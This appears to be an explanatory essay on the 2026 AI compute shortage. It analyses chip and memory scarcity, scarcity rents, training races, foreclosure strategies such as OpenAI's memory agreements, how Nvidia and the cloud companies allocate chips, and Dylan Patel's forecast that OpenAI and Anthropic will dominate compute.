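Huang's best example is advanced packaging, which was one of the main limits on AI chip supply until the industry spent two years repeatedly doubling capacity. TSMC now expands packaging along with its other production. This shows that a determined industry can remove a bottleneck, but logic wafers and memory then became the next ones. Huang also has a commercial reason to reassure customers that Nvidia will be able to supply them.

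Huang's forecast is closer to Dylan Patel's than it sounds. By spring 2029, three years after April 2026, a lab that triples its compute every year would want 27 times as much. The two men disagree mainly about EUV machines. Huang thinks ASML will make plenty once TSMC asks for them, while Dylan Patel thinks TSMC is asking too late and still for too few.

### Electricity and neighbours

Huang worries more about electricity than about chips. He told Dwarkesh Patel that energy projects take a long time, and that the shortage of plumbers and electricians was the hardest to fix. A new data centre in the United States can wait years for a grid connection, so some companies install their own gas turbines. Turbines are scarce enough that, according to Dylan Patel, people have bought them just to resell them.

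Local opposition makes it harder to find sites for data centres. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten US states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centres, by CNBC's count, and sided against the industry in nearly all of them (Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, 2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to *Revolting Against Data Centers* (Capital B, 2026). Opponents objected to higher utility bills, water use and air pollution.

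A town can refuse a data centre without reducing the world's supply of compute, because the developer can build somewhere else. But moving may delay the developer by a year or more, since grid connections and construction permits are tied to a site. Making more chips doesn't shorten that delay. If data centres open late, finished chips pile up in warehouses, and there seem to be too many.

### Did the shortage end in November?

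People have wrongly predicted an end to the compute shortage before. In 2025, most of the industry expected H100 rents to keep falling as the more efficient Blackwell chips arrived. Compute was plentiful at the time. Cloud companies had spare chips and competed on price, and investors criticised them for assuming that a chip would stay useful for six years. The H100's one-year rental price fell to $1.70 in October. Then agents and open-weight models increased demand, and within months the price was rising again.

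Prices could also fall, and there were signs of a surplus in late 2026. According to 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, rents on multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's best chips fell by 30% to 40% within weeks. The head of Featherless AI signed leases of three to five years at 20% below October's average. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a "sudden overhang of supply", and its *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cites brokers who say that some AI startups have rented too much.

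SpaceX cut its price for small groups of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. It is also looking for a new customer for about 50,000 H200s, an older type of chip, because Anthropic won't renew its lease. SpaceX is asking about $5 an hour per chip from early 2027, compared with a market price of $6.53, according to Parekh. These chips probably draw less than 100 megawatts, out of the five gigawatts or more that Anthropic expected to have by the end of the year. Anthropic may be giving them up because it prefers newer chips that do more work for the same electricity, so the decision doesn't show that it has enough compute.

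Hourly rents fell much less than long-term ones. Parekh reports that the hourly rent for a B200 was down about 9% from its peak in early November, after rising 48% since late August. The price of a five-year contract signed in 2026 depends on what a chip will be worth in 2031, while an hourly price reflects what customers need today. The difference suggests buyers expect compute to become cheaper, although most of them can't get it cheaply yet. The investor Michael Burry thinks the fall has only begun, but he has been betting against the AI boom since 2025, and rents rose for most of that time.

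New US rules reportedly stopped Chinese companies from using advanced chips in South-East Asian data centres, so some of those chips became available to American buyers. This adds to supply in the United States but not in the world. Higher borrowing costs and late data centres also reportedly made companies buy fewer chips. Those companies are short of money or buildings instead of chips, so a lab that needs more compute is no better off.

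Smaller customers seem to have gained the most. In EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026), Elon Musk says that groups of up to about 5,000 chips are getting cheaper while some large, tightly connected clusters are getting more expensive. Musk has an interest in saying this because he rents out such clusters, but the claim is plausible. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of chips that can exchange data quickly, and a broker can't assemble those from leftover servers in different cities.

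Better chips and software could also relieve the shortage without new factories. Huang says Nvidia's Blackwell chips are 30 to 50 times as efficient as the previous generation, while Dylan Patel puts the gain in performance per watt at three to five times. Huang's figure includes improvements in software and model design, and applies to the work Blackwell does best. Even the smaller gain lets a lab serve several times as many requests with the same electricity.

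So far, customers have used up these gains. Between late August and late November, Anthropic's token prices fell 49% while B200 rents rose 48%, according to Parekh. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who noticed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. Cheaper AI may not have caused the higher rents, though, because new models also came out during those three months.

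## How does a fixed supply of chips make competition zero-sum?

When chips are plentiful, a new lab lowers prices by adding to the amount of AI work on sale. Once all the chips are in use, a new lab can't add to that amount, so it doesn't lower prices. In the same market as before, customers buy Q units of AI work at a price of P = 100 − Q dollars. If each unit needs one chip and there are only 40 chips, nobody can sell a 41st unit, so the price is $60.

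At that price of $60, one lab would sell 40 units, two would sell 20 each, and four would sell 10 each. Each unit costs $20 to produce, so the labs' combined profit before training is $1,600 regardless of how many labs there are. The customers' surplus also stays the same, at $800. Every unit a new lab sells now comes from another lab, whereas with plentiful chips the fourth lab took 12 of its 16 units from others. Each lab still spends $100 on training, so society does best with one lab, instead of the three that were best when chips were plentiful.

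The gains from competition return as the number of chips grows. The table shows the price of a unit if the labs share the chips equally and compete as Cournot described.

| Chips available | 1 lab | 2 labs | 3 labs | 4 labs | 7 labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | $60 | $60 | $60 | $60 | $60 |
| 50 | $60 | $50 | $50 | $50 | $50 |
| 60 | $60 | $46.67 | $40 | $40 | $40 |
| 70 | $60 | $46.67 | $40 | $36 | $30 |

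A monopolist with 50 chips would sell the output of only 40, because selling more would lower its price. A second lab would use the other ten and bring the price down to $50, but no idle chips would be left for a third. Extra labs therefore lower the price only until all the chips are in use.

Customers could still benefit from having different models to choose from, but a shortage makes rivals less useful as backups. If one lab's model goes offline while the other labs are using all their chips, they can't take on its customers unless they can also get that lab's chips.

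### Who gets the extra $40?

In the 40-chip market, customers pay $60 for a unit that costs $20. Suppose most of that $20 is chip rent. A lab would earn $60 from one more chip, so it would pay almost that much to get it. If several labs bid against each other, the rent rises until most of their $1,600 profit has moved to the chips' owners. Economists call this extra income "scarcity rent", which the owner of an input earns only because its supply cannot grow to meet demand.

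A single lab could keep more of the money, because chip owners would have nobody else to rent to. *Anticompetitive Overbuying by Power Buyers* (Salop, 2005) shows that when the supply of an input is fixed, a dominant buyer can push the input's price down without buying less of it. In a shortage, adding a second lab therefore benefits chip owners rather than customers.

A lab that signed a long contract before the shortage also keeps the extra $40 until the contract ends, while a lab that needs chips at short notice has to pay it. SpaceX, for example, charged Anthropic about four times the usual long-term price. If the long-term price covers the cost of providing the compute, about three-quarters of what Anthropic paid was scarcity rent.

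Memory makers are collecting scarcity rent too. In TechRadar's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman chats up Samsung*, Altman predicts that each memory maker will make about $100 billion of free cash flow in a year. *Altman bets on Samsung, SK as AI race intensifies* (Jie, 2026) reports that TrendForce expects the average price of high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside AI processors, to rise 121% in 2027. Some of that increase reflects a shift to newer, more expensive chips rather than scarcity.

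### What a training race does to rents

Labs also need chips from the same supply for training. Suppose there are Q chips in total, labs use T of them for training, and ordinary users spend a fixed sum W on AI each year. That leaves Q − T chips to serve the users. If labs compete for these users and have no other costs, all of the users' money goes to the owners of those chips, who receive W/(Q − T) per chip a year.

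An owner won't rent out a chip for training for less than it could earn from serving users, so the rent for training must also be W/(Q − T). The labs' total training bill is T times that. With 100 chips and $100 of spending by users, the results are as follows.

| Chips used for training | Chips left for users | Rent per chip | Training bill | Owners' total income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | $1 | $0 | $100 |
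| 50 | 50 | $2 | $100 | $200 |
| 80 | 20 | $5 | $400 | $500 |
| 90 | 10 | $10 | $900 | $1,000 |

When the labs go from 80 training chips to 90, they get an eighth more compute, but their bill more than doubles. Users still spend $100 but get half as much compute for it. The rest of the chip owners' income comes from the labs' investors.

*The Power Game* (2026), an unsigned draft dated June, uses the same formula in a model of two labs racing to improve their AI. It treats users' spending as fixed because better AI eventually makes little difference to everyday tasks. Suppose an AI gets each step of a task right 99% of the time, and one mistake ruins the task. It completes a 10-step task 90% of the time and a 100-step task 37% of the time. If its reliability rises to 99.9% per step, those rates rise to 99% and 90%. A household with short tasks barely notices the improvement, while a company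 with long tasks gets a far more useful product. The race can therefore continue after ordinary users have stopped paying more for better AI.

The draft also finds that two equally good labs won't both choose to do no training. In its model, an effort of *x* uses *x*²/2 units of compute. If a lead of 0.1 is worth $0.10 to a lab and compute costs $1 a unit, gaining that lead costs half a cent. A small enough lead always costs much less than it is worth, so at least one lab will train. This result assumes that the first improvements need very little compute, which may not be true of a frontier model.

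*The Power Game* calls the result about rents "accounting". The result shows where the money goes if training takes up most of the chips, but it doesn't predict how much training labs will do. A longer version, *Reliability, Compute Scarcity, and Frontier AI Races*, adds that users' demand must be close to its limit, that training and serving must be able to use the same chips, and that the prize must grow with a lab's lead. It also acknowledges that nobody has the evidence to test the whole mechanism, because labs don't publish how much compute they use for training.

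High rents in 2026 don't prove that a training race caused them. If users' spending doubles, the rent in the formula doubles too, even if training stays the same. According to TechRadar, OpenAI had to pause new sign-ups for its most expensive ChatGPT plan in September 2026 because demand for its Astra model exceeded its capacity, so users were willing to spend more than they did.

Frontier training also takes a much smaller share of the world's chips than the 80% or 90% in the table. The research group Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute for research, training and inference combined. Some of the remaining chips belong to other labs, but many do other work.

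Building more chips would lower the labs' bill only if labs didn't expand their training in proportion. With 90 chips in training, doubling the total from 100 to 200 would cut the rent from $10 to 91 cents per chip. If labs then doubled their training to 180 chips, the rent would rise to $5 and their bill would return to $900, because the bill depends only on the share of chips that labs use for training.

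A country also can't quickly produce more scientists. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) found that when the US government spent more on research, which is mostly spending on pay, much of the money went into higher pay. Goolsbee estimated that studies which ignored this might have overstated the effect of research funding by 30% to 50%. Companies that received no government money also had to pay their scientists more, so some of them did less research.

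Chip owners are in the same position as Goolsbee's physicists. When one lab spends billions from investors on compute, every lab that rents at the market price pays more. A lab's spending is also a poor measure of its progress during a shortage. In the table, the training bill grows ninefold from the second row to the last, but the number of training chips grows by only 80%.

### Buying chips to keep them from rivals

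If chips are scarce enough, a lab might gain from buying more than it needs. Economists have studied two versions of this strategy, both forms of foreclosure. In one, a company shuts a rival out, and in the other, it makes the rival's inputs more expensive.

Richard Gilbert and David Newbery described the first in an article about patents. *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"* (Salant, 1982) explains their argument that a monopolist could have a reason to win a patent race even against rivals that were better at research. This is called pre-emption. The monopolist may then leave the patent unused, making it what Norbäck and colleagues (2020) call a "sleeping patent".

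The original example, without a limit on chips, shows why a monopolist would outbid a rival for compute. Before training costs, a lab earns $1,600 if it is alone in the market and $711 if it has one competitor. Suppose the rival can enter only by winning a particular compute contract. The contract is worth at most $711 to the rival, but the monopolist would lose $889 if the rival entered. The monopolist can therefore profitably outbid the rival even if it has no use for the chips.

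In the 40-chip market, this motive disappears. If the rival gets 20 of the monopolist's chips, the price stays at $60. The rival gains $800 and the monopolist loses $800, so neither has a reason to outbid the other. A complete shortage makes pre-emption less attractive as a way to protect high prices. A lab might still pre-empt a rival to protect a technical lead, since a rival without chips can't train a better model.

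Leaving chips idle also costs much more than leaving patents idle. At the long-term price, a gigawatt of unused chips would cost about $12 billion a year, and the chips would lose value as newer ones came out. A lab would probably use the extra chips for research, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether it bought too many.

Salant objected that Gilbert and Newbery had implicitly assumed that nobody could sell a patent after winning it. If companies can sell patents, the one that is better at research wins the race, because it can sell the patent to whoever values it most. Labs can similarly sublet chips, so a lab that withholds them from a rival gives up whatever the rival would have paid. It would withhold them only if the rival's progress would cost it more than that.

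The other strategy is raising rivals' costs. Suppose labs A and B each rent 40 of the 100 chips for training, at $5 each. If A rents one more chip, the rent rises to $5.26 per chip. B then pays $10.53 more for the same 40 chips. A's bill rises by $15.79, so A would be foolish to do this just to hurt B.

If A had already rented its first 40 chips at a fixed price, however, the extra chip would cost A only $5.26 and would still cost B $10.53. *Cost-Raising Strategies* (Salop and Scheffman, 1986) makes a similar point about companies that produce some of their own inputs. If a company makes half of what it needs, a $10 rise in the market price adds only $5 to its average cost. If its rivals buy everything on the market and raise their own prices by $10 to cover the increase, the company can do the same and earn $5 more on every unit.

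Google makes its own TPUs, and other labs have long contracts at fixed prices, so higher rents hurt them less than they hurt a newcomer. But Salop and Scheffman's condition is hard to meet. The strategy is profitable only if the price the company can charge rises by more than its own average cost. In AI, rivals with cheaper chips or open-weight models might keep that price down.

*Anticompetitive Exclusion* (Krattenmaker and Salop, 1986) proposes judging such cases by whether a company's conduct puts its rivals at a cost disadvantage, and whether that disadvantage lets the company raise its own price. The first can happen without the second. For example, a new lab might pay much more for chips because OpenAI had bought so many, but customers might still get a cheap model from Google.

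Large purchases can also have innocent explanations. Salop lists growing demand, a new production method that needs more of the input, larger stocks to protect against shortages, and mistakes about future sales. All four are plausible for an AI lab in 2026. A lab that bought an input it never used, or kept chips idle while refusing good offers for them, would be better evidence of a hostile motive.

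### OpenAI's memory agreements

On 1 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced partnerships with Samsung and SK Hynix to support Stargate, its programme for building data centres. The two companies planned to expand production of advanced memory, "targeting 900,000 DRAM wafer starts per month". DRAM is the working memory in almost every computer, and manufacturers stack it to make high-bandwidth memory. The target was more than 40% of the world's DRAM capacity, which Tom's Hardware put at about 2.07 million wafers a month.

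The target of 900,000 memory wafers a month was far more than OpenAI needed at the time. At 170,000 wafers per gigawatt, it would be enough for about 64 gigawatts of compute a year, roughly twice what Dylan Patel expected the whole world to add in 2026. Even if OpenAI kept tripling its compute every year, it would add about 36 gigawatts in 2028, which would require little more than half of the target.

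Some people, including writers at the technology site Notebookcheck, concluded that OpenAI was trying to keep fast memory from its rivals. Notebookcheck cited reports that OpenAI employees had been buying up memory kits in ordinary shops. Those reports came from unnamed retailers and suppliers, and even if they were true, they wouldn't prove that OpenAI bought the memory to deny it to others.

The agreements did not oblige OpenAI to buy anything. Jie calls the 900,000 wafers a production target, not a binding order, and The Deep Dive's *OpenAI Locked Up 40% of Global RAM* calls the documents letters of intent. OpenAI presented the partnerships as a way to increase supply. If the partnerships had led Samsung and SK Hynix to build factories sooner, rival labs would eventually have had more memory to buy too.

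A letter of intent could still raise rivals' costs. Salop describes a bidder who pushes up the price its rivals pay, then loses the auction and so pays nothing itself. Other buyers who believed that OpenAI would take 40% of the world's memory had reason to order early, and The Deep Dive reports that contract prices jumped after the announcement. But data centres' demand for memory was growing anyway, so the timing doesn't show how much of the increase the agreements caused.

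OpenAI was also badly placed to profit from expensive memory, because it needed enormous amounts itself and a letter of intent didn't give it a fixed price. In late October 2026, with memory still short, Altman was back in South Korea to meet Samsung and SK executives. Samsung had sold its whole 2027 supply of high-bandwidth memory, and SK Hynix had contracted or was negotiating to sell nearly all its output through 2029. TechRadar reports that neither company announced a new memory deal with OpenAI. If OpenAI had cornered the market a year earlier, it would have been in a stronger position.

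This reporting includes no document or named witness showing that OpenAI meant to deprive its rivals of memory. The agreements fit Salop's innocent explanations better, since a company that expected to grow very quickly had good reason to worry about running out. They would have affected other buyers in the same way whatever OpenAI intended.

Many of those buyers weren't AI labs. In June 2026, American trade associations for carmakers, medical device companies, retailers and others asked the US government to deal with the shortage, according to *AI Has a Memory Problem* by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. CSIS expected data centres to use about 70% of the world's memory in 2026. Altman has complained that it is "quite terrible" to have so much DRAM in personal computers. AI labs can all get more memory at once if other industries get less,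 so competition that looks positive-sum among labs may still be zero-sum among all buyers of memory.

### When the labs' total gain can grow

A fixed number of chips can still produce more or less value, depending partly on who has them.

Labs earn different amounts from the same compute. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dylan Patel described how Anthropic could spend $10 on inference, earn $50 from customers and put the profit into training. If another lab earned $20 from the same $10 of compute, moving that compute to Anthropic would increase the two labs' total revenue by $30. High rents encourage such moves because the lab that earns less can make more by subletting its chips than by using them.

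A lab's revenue is an imperfect guide to how useful its chips are. A lab with rich investors can outbid a more productive one for years, and a lab that gives away an important discovery earns nothing from it directly. But scarcity rent does some good if it helps move chips to people who can do more with them.

Labs can also get more work out of the same chips by using better methods. Suppose a researcher discovers how to do a third more work with each chip, and every lab copies the idea. In the 40-chip market, two labs could then together sell 53 units instead of 40, and the price would fall from $60 to about $47. A monopolist with the same discovery would still sell 40 units at $60 and use the spare chips for something else. Better methods can therefore restore the benefit of competition without more chips, as long as more than one lab can use them.

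This weakens the zero-sum argument considerably, because software and model design have improved quickly, although the labs' secrecy slows the spread of new methods.

High prices also pay for more supply. A new memory factory costs $15 to 20 billion, according to CSIS. If Altman is right about the memory makers' profits, each company could pay for at least five factories with one year of free cash flow. Factories take years to build, so the contest can be close to zero-sum this year and positive-sum over a decade. A lab that bids aggressively for memory hurts its rivals now, but also gives manufacturers a reason to build capacity those rivals can use later.

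Finally, customers gain as well as the labs. In the 40-chip market, some customers would have paid almost $100 for a unit they got for $60. Customers' combined surplus is $800, a third of the total, and it stays the same when one lab wins chips from another. Even if Anthropic's gain exactly equaled OpenAI's loss, millions of people would still be better off because both companies were using their chips to answer questions.

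The zero-sum claim is most accurate over a short period when every suitable chip is in use, the labs earn similar amounts per chip, and nobody finds a better way to use the chips. It covers the labs' profits and market shares, not the value of AI to everyone else.

### When the contest becomes negative-sum

A contest is negative-sum if the parties together lose more than they gain. A race to train models can become negative-sum for the labs if they all spend more and none gets ahead.

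Suppose A and B each rent 25 of the 100 chips for training at $2 per chip, so each pays $50. Both then increase their training to 40 chips to avoid falling behind. The rent rises to $5 per chip, and each now pays $200. If the extra training only preserves their relative positions, together they have lost $300. The chip owners receive that $300, so it isn't lost to society. But the number of chips serving users falls from 50 to 20, and users get nothing in return unless the extra training produces better models.

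Adding labs can have a similar effect. In the 40-chip market, training used no chips. But at $20 a chip, the $100 each lab spends on training would rent five. If these five have to come out of the 40, each new lab reduces the total that all the labs can sell. The next table assumes that each chip still costs society $20, whether it trains a model or serves customers.

| Labs | Chips for training | Units sold | Price | Customers' surplus | Total surplus |
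|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 35 | $65 | $612.50 | $2,087.50 |
| 2 | 10 | 30 | $70 | $450 | $1,750 |
| 4 | 20 | 20 | $80 | $200 | $1,000 |

The second lab now raises the price by $5 and reduces the total surplus by $337.50. When chips were plentiful, its training cost $100. The loss is larger now because the training takes five chips that customers would have paid $65 to $70 each to use.

A second lab could still be worth having if its research, or the pressure it put on the first, improved the models enough to make each of the 30 remaining units worth over $11.25 more to customers. Labs that pursue different ideas are more likely to achieve this than labs that repeat each other's experiments.

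The table also assumes that each lab trains on five chips, however many labs there are. If two labs each used half as many, adding the second would leave just as many chips for customers, though both labs might have worse models. A monopolist might train on more than five chips if it feared a new rival or hoped to make a discovery. So during a shortage, the number of labs matters less to customers than how much compute the labs use for training and how much of that training repeats work another lab has already done.

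## Who gets the chips when there are not enough?

In 2026, some compute went to the highest bidder, but most was allocated in other ways. Nvidia says it runs a queue, cloud companies take what they want from their own machines before renting out the rest, and labs sign contracts for data centres before they are built. The method affects the number of labs, because an auction favours whoever earns most from a chip today, while a queue, or an owner serving itself first, can leave some chips for labs that earn less.

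### Nvidia's queue

In April 2026, Jensen Huang told Dwarkesh Patel how Nvidia divides its chips among customers. Nvidia first works out a forecast with each customer, because chips and data centres both take a long time to build. The forecast doesn't reserve any chips, so the customer still has to place a purchase order. Nvidia then fills orders "first in, first out", but if a customer's data centre isn't ready, it may serve another customer first to keep its deliveries moving.

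Huang told Patel that Nvidia never sells to the highest bidder, because that would be "a bad business practice". Nvidia quotes a price and sticks to it even if demand soars, so that customers can depend on it.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who owns Nvidia shares, doesn't believe this account. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, he argues that a strict queue would have produced a different pattern of deliveries, and that for years Nvidia charged too little to bring demand down to supply. He has no inside information, but if Nvidia sells chips for less than they are worth, a place near the front of the queue is valuable, and large customers have a strong reason to ask for favours.

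Nvidia can also influence who joins the queue. Huang rejected Patel's suggestion that Nvidia steers scarce chips towards small cloud companies, but said that CoreWeave, one of the best known, would not exist without Nvidia's support. Nvidia has reportedly invested $2 billion in CoreWeave and guaranteed up to $6.3 billion more. A company needs money to order chips and a finished building to put them in, so Nvidia can help a customer get chips without moving anyone up the queue. It has a motive to help smaller cloud companies because five hyperscalers provide about 60% of its revenue and some of them design competing chips.

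The first company to receive a chip can rent it to another company that would earn more from it. Suppose a lab that can earn $20,000 a year from a chip orders before a lab that can earn $50,000. If the first lab rents the chip to the second for $35,000 a year, both are better off. The first lab collects the scarcity rent because it ordered earlier, but the second lab, which would have won an auction, uses the chip. SpaceX did something similar when it rented Nvidia chips to Anthropic.

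### Owners serve themselves first

According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic rented almost all of their compute from companies that have other uses for the same machines.

Microsoft has been unusually open about how it divides its chips. Early in 2026, its cloud business, Azure, grew more slowly than investors had expected. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, explained why on an earnings call, which Ben Thompson quotes in Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute*. Microsoft first gave chips to its own Copilot products, then to research and its newly hired AI staff, and Azure's customers got "the remainder". Hood said Azure's growth would have been above 40% if it had received all the GPUs that came online in the previous two quarters.

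Hood had an incentive to blame a disappointing number on a shortage rather than weak demand. But her account is easier to believe because telling Azure's customers that they come last is also bad for business. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, added that Microsoft's own products have higher margins and bring in more money over a customer's lifetime. OpenAI is an Azure customer, so Microsoft's assistant for office workers competes with ChatGPT for chips as well as users.

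Meta can refuse to rent out any of its chips. 量子位's *硅谷AI现状：谁有算力谁是爹* (2026), a Chinese account based partly on Western reporting, says that Dario Amodei asked Meta for compute and Meta politely declined. In April, Thompson thought Meta could serve consumers without an opportunity cost, because it had no cloud customers. By August, Dylan Patel was saying that Meta could either use its chips or rent them out at enormous margins. At those margins, Meta gives up a lot of money whenever it keeps a chip for itself.

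It may still be right for Google and Meta to keep their chips. Meta's lab would probably fall further behind if it had to outbid Anthropic for every chip, since it earns much less from its models than Anthropic does. Owning chips lets Google and Meta fund frontier research from their advertising profits for years, which helps keep the number of serious competitors above two.

### Early contracts and late purchases

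A lab that owns no chips can reserve capacity years in advance. Builders usually agree a price before construction starts because lenders want to see a signed contract. For this reason, Dylan Patel expects most compute to cost less than $20 billion per gigawatt per year even at the end of 2027. Companies such as Meta and SpaceX can pay for construction themselves, so they can wait until the machines are running and then charge $25 billion or more.

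Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to 钛媒体's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026). That included $5 billion of short-term commitments, at prices well above those in its multi-year contracts.

Anthropic has also reserved a great deal of computing power for later years. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) puts the company's purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, nearly all for compute and related infrastructure. About half is due by the end of 2030. The total is 11 times Anthropic's annual revenue at October's rate. In September, Parekh put OpenAI's compute deals at $750 billion, though the two figures may not cover the same kinds of contract.

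These commitments assure a lab of its supply of computing power and its suppliers of their income, but the lab bears the risk that customers won't appear. Smaller companies get harsher terms. According to 量子位, some cloud companies now ask them for multi-year contracts, up to 30% of the money upfront, and sometimes a guarantor.

### Dylan Patel's forecast

In August 2026, Dylan Patel predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would soon control most of the world's usable compute. He expected each to grow from about two gigawatts to more than five during 2026, and the two together to take about 30% of the compute added that year. He expected their share of added compute to rise to 40% to 50% in 2027, based on contracts already signed.

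He thought the two labs would need 70% to 80% of the new compute added in 2028 to reach a combined 100 gigawatts that year. The table applies his percentages to his estimates of worldwide growth.

| Year | Added worldwide | Share going to the two labs | Added by the two labs | Their total at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 30 GW | About 30% | 9 GW | About 13 GW |
| 2027 | 50 GW | 40–50% | 20–25 GW | 33–38 GW |
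| 2028 | 70 GW | 70–80% | 49–56 GW | 82–94 GW |

Even with 80% of the new supply in 2028, the two labs would reach 100 gigawatts only if the world added 80 gigawatts, which Patel considers the upper limit. He estimates that total world compute will be over 200 gigawatts by then, so the two labs would have a little under half of it, measured by electricity use. Their share of computing power would be higher, because more of their machines would be new and new chips do several times as much work per watt.

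Patel's reason is that the two labs can outbid everyone else. A megawatt of compute costs $10 to 15 million a year. Almost anyone can earn slightly more than that by downloading an open-weight model such as Kimi and selling access to it, while Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million per megawatt. If the price rises to $25 million, the company running Kimi would lose money and have to stop, but Anthropic would still earn twice what it spends on compute. Patel thinks revenue could reach $70 to 80 million per megawatt by the end of 2027, which would let the leading labs bid even higher.

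### Does the evidence support it?

*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates how much compute each of five labs used, measured by the number of Nvidia H100s that could do the same work. The last column of the table below compares these estimates with the 16 million H100 equivalents that Epoch thinks were running worldwide.

| Lab | H100 equivalents, December 2025 | 90% range | Share of world total |
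|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

OpenAI and Anthropic together therefore began 2026 with about 18% of the world's AI compute, and all five labs had less than 40%. This fits Patel's forecast, since a company that takes 30% of new supply will raise its share of the total. But the two labs' share would have to grow a lot to match the forecast, and Google DeepMind may have had more compute than either of them.

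Growth rates also suggest that the top labs' share of computing power will rise. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2025, while the world's tripled. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) calculates that if the top two labs started with 20% of the world's computing power and kept growing a third faster than the world, they would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Patel expects a faster rise, to more than half by the end of 2028.

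His forecast for 2027 also looks high compared with OpenAI's own plans. The table implies 16 to 19 gigawatts for each lab by the end of that year. According to Epoch, OpenAI's internal forecast was in the "low double-digit" gigawatts, and Epoch uses 12 as an example. Part of the gap arises because Patel counts the machines that cloud companies use to sell a lab's models. Epoch thinks these would add about a quarter to OpenAI's total, which would bring 12 gigawatts up to 15. OpenAI may also have signed more contracts since it made its forecast.

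We can check the claim about revenue against Anthropic's accounts. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company took in $17 billion that quarter and spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure. That is $1.72 of revenue per dollar spent, far below Patel's $50 for every $10 (or $5 per dollar). But his ratio covers only inference, which he estimates uses about 40% of labs' compute. On that assumption, Anthropic spent roughly $4 billion on serving customers and took in $4.30 for each of those dollars.

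So the $50 million figure is believable for the machines that serve customers, but average revenue per megawatt across the whole company is much lower because most of the machines are used for research. If Anthropic had around four gigawatts at the time, it was earning about $17 million a year per megawatt. Patel describes his figure of $70 to 80 million for late 2027 as a company-wide average. If that average includes the research machines, revenue per megawatt would have to grow more than fourfold in just over a year.

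### What could slow the two labs down

Patel himself names several obstacles to the labs taking 70% of the world's new compute. They would have to pay $25 million, $30 million or even $50 million per megawatt, because they would be bidding against companies that can use the same machines profitably. A lab that earns $50 million per megawatt and pays $12 million keeps $38 million. If the cost rises to $40 million, it keeps $10 million and has much less to spend on research.

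Anthropic's spending on compute rose from 48% of its revenue in the second quarter to 58% in the third, and the company returned to an operating loss. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) finds that this spending was growing about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's about threefold. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Hutcheson, 2026) concludes from Anthropic's case that financing is unlikely to be the first thing that stops the expansion of compute.

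Google, Meta and Amazon might also refuse to sell compute. All three have their own models, and Patel doubts that they would give up as much compute as his 2028 scenario requires. A large enough offer might change their minds, but selling would help a competitor get further ahead.

Another obstacle is that labs hold back their best models. In August, OpenAI had not yet released Astra and had paused training for two weeks, while Anthropic was keeping a successor to Mythos private. If a lab holds back its better model, cheaper rivals catch up with its public one, its revenue per megawatt stops rising, and it can no longer outbid everyone. Chinese open-weight labs benefit because they face fewer delays.

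That obstacle had shrunk by the end of the year. OpenAI released Astra in September, and both labs released new flagship models in November. Prices and the owners' reluctance to sell look like more lasting obstacles. The two labs will probably keep increasing their share. But Patel's dates depend on revenue per megawatt rising faster than the price of compute, and in the third quarter Anthropic's costs rose faster than its revenue.

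### The most compute or the most customers?

In June 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that if models keep improving quickly and the leading labs stay roughly level, the lab with the most compute will win (Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI's Plan To Win*). He said that perhaps 10 or 20 million people were using AI agents, while ChatGPT had about a billion users who had barely begun to use agents. He argued that there would never be enough compute for everyone who wanted it, so the lab that had ordered the most could serve the most people.

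Ben Thompson disagrees, and argued in April that the lab with the best product attracts the most customers, whose money buys the compute. His example was Anthropic's deal for a large part of Google's TPU supply. TSMC could make only a limited number of chips, so Anthropic was in effect taking them from Google, one of its main rivals. He expected Anthropic to buy more compute from cloud companies, at a high price.

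OpenAI and Anthropic took opposite sides. OpenAI had just told investors that its larger supply of compute gave it an advantage over Anthropic. Anthropic's Amodei had spent months criticising rivals for "YOLO-ing", slang for taking reckless risks. In *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, Kim thought that Sam Altman had been right to spend so much and that Anthropic would suffer for having underestimated demand.

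At first, the evidence supported Thompson's side. Anthropic began 2026 with about two-thirds of OpenAI's compute, yet *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) put Anthropic's annual revenue rate at $65 billion by the end of July, compared with just over $40 billion for OpenAI in August. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic's share of American companies' AI spending had risen to 40%, while OpenAI's had fallen from 50% to 27%. Anthropic also arranged for more compute, including about 3.5 gigawatts through a deal with Google and Broadcom starting in 2027.

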